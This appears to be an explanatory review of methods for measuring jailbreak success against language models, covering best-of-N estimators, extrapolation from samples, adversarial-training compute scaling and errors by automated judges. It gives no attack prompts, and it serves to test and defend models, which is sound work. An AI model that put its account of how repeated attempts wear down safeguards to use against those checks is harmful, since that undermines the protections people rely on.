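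Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next word, doesn't fully remove the randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To estimate $S(k)$, an evaluator can make $n$ attempts at each request, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes $c$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased estimator that comes from research on code generation:

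$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

This is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ recorded ones include a success. Using $c/n$ in place of $p_i$ gives a biased estimate. If the true chance of success per attempt is 1% and both $n$ and $k$ are 100, that method gives about 47% on average instead of 63%, mainly because 37% of the time the evaluator sees no successes and so predicts that there will never be any.

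The difference between models A and B also appears in real models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but lifted it slightly above zero for others that had almost never succeeded, and over 49 attempts the second effect mattered more.

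### Attack effort against adversarially trained models

The most direct evidence on adversarial training comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then trained them adversarially, adding 200 new attacked examples each round. They measured attack success by the same new-error rate used for images.

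On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. In one test with Pythia on the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute per example succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, an attack with the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time. But success still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute.

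Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly the attacker's and defender's compute needs grow. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep success at 2%. This held for every model size they tested, although the defender did relatively better with larger models. The attacks used in training always put their text at the end of the prompt, and robustness carried over only partly to attacks that put it elsewhere. Large models kept most of their robustness when the text came shortly before the end, but no model size reliably withstood text at the start.

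The study's main attack was white-box, and its results plot success against compute, so they don't give a success curve for repeated black-box attempts. The models were classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, so success rose because the attack searched longer rather than because the model sampled a different response. The formula for $S(k)$ can still apply to such a classifier if the attacker draws each trial input independently, as one of the study's baseline attacks does. Then $p_i$ is the share of possible trial inputs that fool the model on example $i$, and it is zero for examples the attack can never break.

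Compute is a useful measure when some attempts use more of it than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also converts queries into compute, and argues that this reveals differences that success rates don't show.

The amount of adversarial training needed depends on the training recipe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute it takes to bring the success rate of a white-box attack down to 10% and keep it there at the next check. On three classification tasks, larger models needed less defence compute, relative to their pretraining compute, to reach this target. Under another recipe, attack success never fell below 15% to 35%, so the compute needed to reach 10% was censored, like the number of queries needed to succeed when an attack fails.

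### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request a thousand times is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They fit it to the successes in $n$ attempts per request, then predict success within a larger number $N$ as

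$$S(N) \approx 1 - \left(1 - S(n)\right) \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. If many do, $\alpha$ is small and success grows slowly. One passage in the paper associates a small $\alpha$ with rapid growth, but the formula implies the opposite. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the predicted success rate is 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000.

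Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three attacks, two chat models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they used the beta method to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The largest error was about six points, where they predicted 82.5% and measured 88.6%. The biased method, which uses $c/n$ in place of $p_i$, had a mean error of 12.04 points and never predicted too high a rate.

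The most successful attack can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, under the same judge, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack.

These predictions depend on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh prove that $n$ attempts per request determine only the averages of $p_i, p_i^2, \dots, p_i^n$, so even with unlimited requests, the same data are generally compatible with several success rates beyond $n$ attempts. They illustrate this with maths and coding problems that models had attempted 10,000 times each. With only 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts would have been between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and dataset. With 64 attempts, the range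 shrank to about 3% in two of the four cases.

The beta method's accuracy is therefore good evidence that it can extrapolate to ten times as many attempts in similar settings, but not that it can extrapolate from ten attempts to a million. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also averages $1-(1-p)^k$ over a fitted distribution, so its predictions depend on a similar assumption. A new training method could change the shape of the distribution, and Feng and colleagues had not adversarially trained either of the chat models in their test themselves.

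### At least one success, or success every time

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. A published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model fails the first condition. The attacks had success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first got 392 responses per request and the second got one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would reach a 98% success rate with 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

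Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the number of attempts could explain the results of a large study that gave each attack about 50 attempts per request. The study's best attack succeeded on 88% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, while the unaltered requests succeeded on 31% with one attempt. When Chouldechova's team sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a high temperature, 83% of requests succeeded. The remaining five-point gap isn't reliable because the judges weren't identical, but most of the attack's apparent advantage came from the extra attempts.

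Some of the requests in that study were also not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Such requests raise the success rate in the same way as images that a classifier gets wrong without an attack. Howe and colleagues avoided this in their test on a chat model by counting only requests that the model had refused before the attack.

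*The Great Pretender* uses a much stricter criterion, under which a jailbreak counts only if the judge finds it harmful in all $k$ repeated evaluations. If each evaluation independently has a chance $p$ of a harmful verdict, all $k$ agree with probability $p^k$. Requiring one success out of $k$ and requiring $k$ out of $k$ therefore move the rate in opposite directions:

| Chance each time | At least one of ten | All ten |
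|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models with two judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they plotted. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

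The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they conclude that it came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the model would comply again if someone resubmitted the prompt. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the paper describes its test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With only ten, a single prompt changes each run's result by ten percentage points.

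The strict criterion can also apply during the attack, so that the attacker keeps a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the share of prompts that later passed ten evaluations by 12 to 30 percentage points. The paper calls this setting a generation budget, but it controls how strict the acceptance rule is, not how many attempts the attacker gets. One of the attacks could try up to 10,000 candidates per request under any acceptance rule.

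A developer worried about even one dangerous answer getting out needs to know how often an attack succeeds at least once, while someone checking whether a particular prompt works reliably needs the rate of repeated success. A paper should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had and how many of the evaluations had to succeed for the attack to count as successful.

### Errors by the judge

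If the true success rate is $a$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the expected reported rate for single attempts is

$$t\,a + f\,(1 - a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe models can appear different. Both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

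A judge's false positives accumulate with repeated attempts. If they are independent and each attempt has probability $f$ of producing one, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the responses from a model that never complies, the model's reported success rate would be 63% at 100 attempts, and its curve would be identical to model A's. Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge may repeatedly misread responses to the same request, and the reported success rate would then grow more slowly.

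The same judge can distort the results more for a robust model than for a weak one. Suppose it recognises 90% of successful attempts and wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes. If 30% of attempts on a weak model succeed, about 3% of the flagged responses are mistakes, compared with about 92% if 0.1% of attempts on a robust model succeed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models, all of which a judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. On a subset with equal numbers of each, four other judges often performed close to random guessing. The selection made these cases hard, so the judges could be much more accurate on all responses, including plain refusals.

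In one comparison in the paper, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which sampled many responses, had the lowest rate after correction for false positives. But *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which had people check 400 flagged responses, found that false positives often affected results from repeated sampling less than results from a single response. Most of its runs contained several harmful responses, so misjudging one seldom changed the result.

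The two findings are compatible if the number of flagged responses per request differs. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 92%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Stopping early also limits later checks, because a second judge can then check only the responses collected up to that point.

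*A Coin Flip for Safety* has no human labels for adversarially trained models, and it warns that such defences may change how models write and make judging harder. An evaluator comparing an adversarially trained chat model with a normal one would first need people to label a random sample of responses from each, including some that the judge did not flag. With labels for flagged responses alone, the evaluator could correct for false positives but would not know how many successes the judge had missed.
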